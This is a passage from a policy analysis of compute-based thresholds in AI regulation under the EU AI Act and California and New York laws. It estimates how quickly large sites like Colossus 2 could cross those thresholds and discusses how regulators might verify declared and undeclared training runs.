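All these speeds are without sparsity. At 16 bits, the H100s need almost 150 MW of IT power, and an AI site that size would have been exceptionally large in 2023. Based on Nvidia's design for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, 2,900 Rubin GPUs would need about 7 MW. A new version of the rule would therefore have to specify a number format or adjust for bit length, as the Total Processing Performance measure in export controls does.

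California's legislature used the same speed in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's definition of a computing cluster, given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also required a network faster than 100 gigabits per second but did not require the machines to be in one place. The bill would have made cluster operators identify customers who bought enough computing to train a model above its threshold.

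The current EU and state model rules place their duties on developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. SpaceX therefore has duties as the developer of Grok, but not for a model that Anthropic trains on chips rented from SpaceX. The FRONTIER Act's definitions don't include a hardware threshold either.

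### How soon a large site could pass the model thresholds

At its late November size of 1,475,000 H100e, Colossus 2 has a peak 8-bit speed of 2.92 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The time it needs to reach a threshold is:

time = threshold ÷ (peak speed × share of the site × MFU)

The Commission uses the 10²³ FLOP figure in the table as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. Models above that figure have lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy.

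| Use of Colossus 2 | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site at peak speed | 34 seconds | 57 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| Whole site at 35% MFU | 98 seconds | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |
| A quarter of the site at 20% MFU | 11 minutes | 19 hours | 8 days |

The first two rows ignore the problems of using a whole site for one run. The last row uses the middle values from the earlier estimate of a realistic run, and the model would still pass the higher threshold in about a week.

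Much smaller systems can also pass these thresholds. About 32,000 H100e running at 20% of their 8-bit peak can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is equivalent to about 13,000 GB200s, which need about 28 MW of IT power. Under the same conditions, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3,200 H100e, or 18 racks of GB200s using less than 3 MW.

### The case for computing thresholds

Computing hardware is easier to monitor than algorithms or data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the largest training runs depend on big, expensive, visible sites and on chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*,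 write that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for leading models.

Developers also know roughly how much computation a model will need before they train it. Belfield accepts that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but people often discover those only after training or even after release, when someone may already have stolen or misused the model. A compute threshold can trigger checks earlier, and it exempts companies that could never afford a run of that size. The Commission adds that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

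One argument for hardware thresholds is that outsiders can detect chips and buildings. The EU and the two states instead base their thresholds on training compute, which developers can calculate in advance, although outsiders can't see it.

Belfield's case also depends on more computing continuing to drive progress in AI. Belfield writes that it would be weaker if scaling laws broke down, companies couldn't get enough power in one place, or algorithms or methods of training across sites improved significantly. Algorithms have improved a great deal, and Google, OpenAI and Meta have all linked separate buildings or sites for training.

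### Objections

Models trained with more compute aren't always more capable, let alone more dangerous. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4.5 (about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) meets California's definition of a frontier model, while the more capable GPT-5 (about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) does not. If the estimate for GPT-5 is too low by a factor of three, GPT-5 would also meet the definition.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as hardware improves. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. The largest training run may by now have used around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 500 times that threshold. Bertuzzi wrote that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission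 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

Algorithmic progress causes the opposite problem. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using about 7 × 10²⁵ and stay below the states' threshold.

Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. The EU's category is for models that match the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise its threshold as those models improve. If lawmakers are worried about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they may need to lower the threshold as that ability takes less computing to train. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that models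 from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

Later training makes it harder to tell when a model passes a threshold. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pretraining starts as part of the same model, so further reinforcement learning could push it over the threshold after release, and developers must keep track of the total computation. Distillation is a bigger gap in the rules, because a student model can gain abilities from a teacher model without the student's developer having to count the teacher's training. Computation that a model uses to answer a question doesn't count as training either, even when longer reasoning gives better answers.

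Training across several sites is a problem mainly for hardware thresholds. Under the 2023 order, a company with three linked data centers of 0.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second each would have had no cluster to report. A model threshold applies to the total computation used in training, wherever the chips are.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders reply that a threshold only has to select the models that deserve a closer look. The EU's system works roughly this way. A developer whose model is above 10²⁵ can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers can't avoid the classification by citing their safety measures, since a model with good safeguards still has the underlying risks.

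The reply is less convincing for the state laws. SB 53 does not cover a general-purpose model below 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to exclude such models and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. Above the threshold, large developers must describe how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. This works somewhat like a second filter, but the developers choose the criteria themselves.

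Replacing computing thresholds with capability tests would be difficult now. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using training compute for now, despite its flaws as a measure, and asks the EU to add a capability-based alternative. It also acknowledges that models quickly reach the top scores on existing benchmarks and that testers lack standard methods. These are good reasons to use compute as the first of several tests, but they give little support to a fixed threshold that regulators can't raise or lower.

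### What a regulator could verify

A regulator could use a supercomputer's size mainly to decide which owners to ask about training runs. The size of Colossus 2 shows that someone could train a model there that exceeds every current threshold. It doesn't show whether anyone has done so, or whether the developer was SpaceX, Anthropic or another customer. A regulator can rule out a site by size only if the site is very small and isn't used for joint training with others. Searching for sites by size would work badly for the EU threshold, because a site of less than 3 MW can pass it in 90 days and would be easy to miss.

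Erben and colleagues treat verifying declared and undeclared training runs as separate problems. To check a declared run, a regulator would need the number of active parameters and training tokens, and records of reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The cloud provider could supply the customer's name, the dates and the chip-hours for the regulator to compare with this information.

Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, but its cloud provider recorded 30.84 million H100-hours, as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time at their 16-bit peak, so the declared total implies an MFU of 8%. That is suspiciously low for pretraining, and the regulator could ask for the training logs. The low MFU wouldn't prove that the developer lied, because reinforcement learning can run at an MFU that low, and some of the chip-hours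 may have gone to experiments.

The Commission can make this comparison because it receives the developer's estimate and method. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand more information and fine companies that break the rules. California's required reports don't include an estimate that anyone could check, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

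An undeclared run is harder to find because there is no estimate to check. Belfield proposes that auditors receive detailed, anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers. One method, which Belfield credits to Shavit (2023), is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating.

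That protects trade secrets, but it also limits what the method can show, because chips are in use when they serve customers as well as when they train models. On a site like Colossus 2, auditors would expect most chips to be in use at any time, so they would also need records of which customer had each group of chips and some way to tell training from inference. Reinforcement learning would make even that distinction unreliable, because it consists largely of inference.

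Belfield also suggests inspections to check chips for tampering, and a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number. Auditors could follow each chip from the factory to its owner, and later chips might report their own location. Because the registry would track chips rather than buildings, it would help find small sites that satellites miss. It would still show only where a developer could have trained a model.

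These methods would be much more practical with a threshold close to today's largest runs. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 930,000 H100e for 90 days, even at 35% MFU. Colossus 2 and Abilene are the only single sites known to be that large, although a company could combine several smaller ones. Inspectors could realistically visit the sites involved, but they couldn't watch every group of 18 racks.

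Belfield wrote when the US order was still in force and expected governments to build on its reporting requirements. For the longer term, Belfield proposed an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with advanced chips available only to countries whose rules it had certified. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the EU had backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, and without its cooperation such a body could not make access to American chips depend on inspections.
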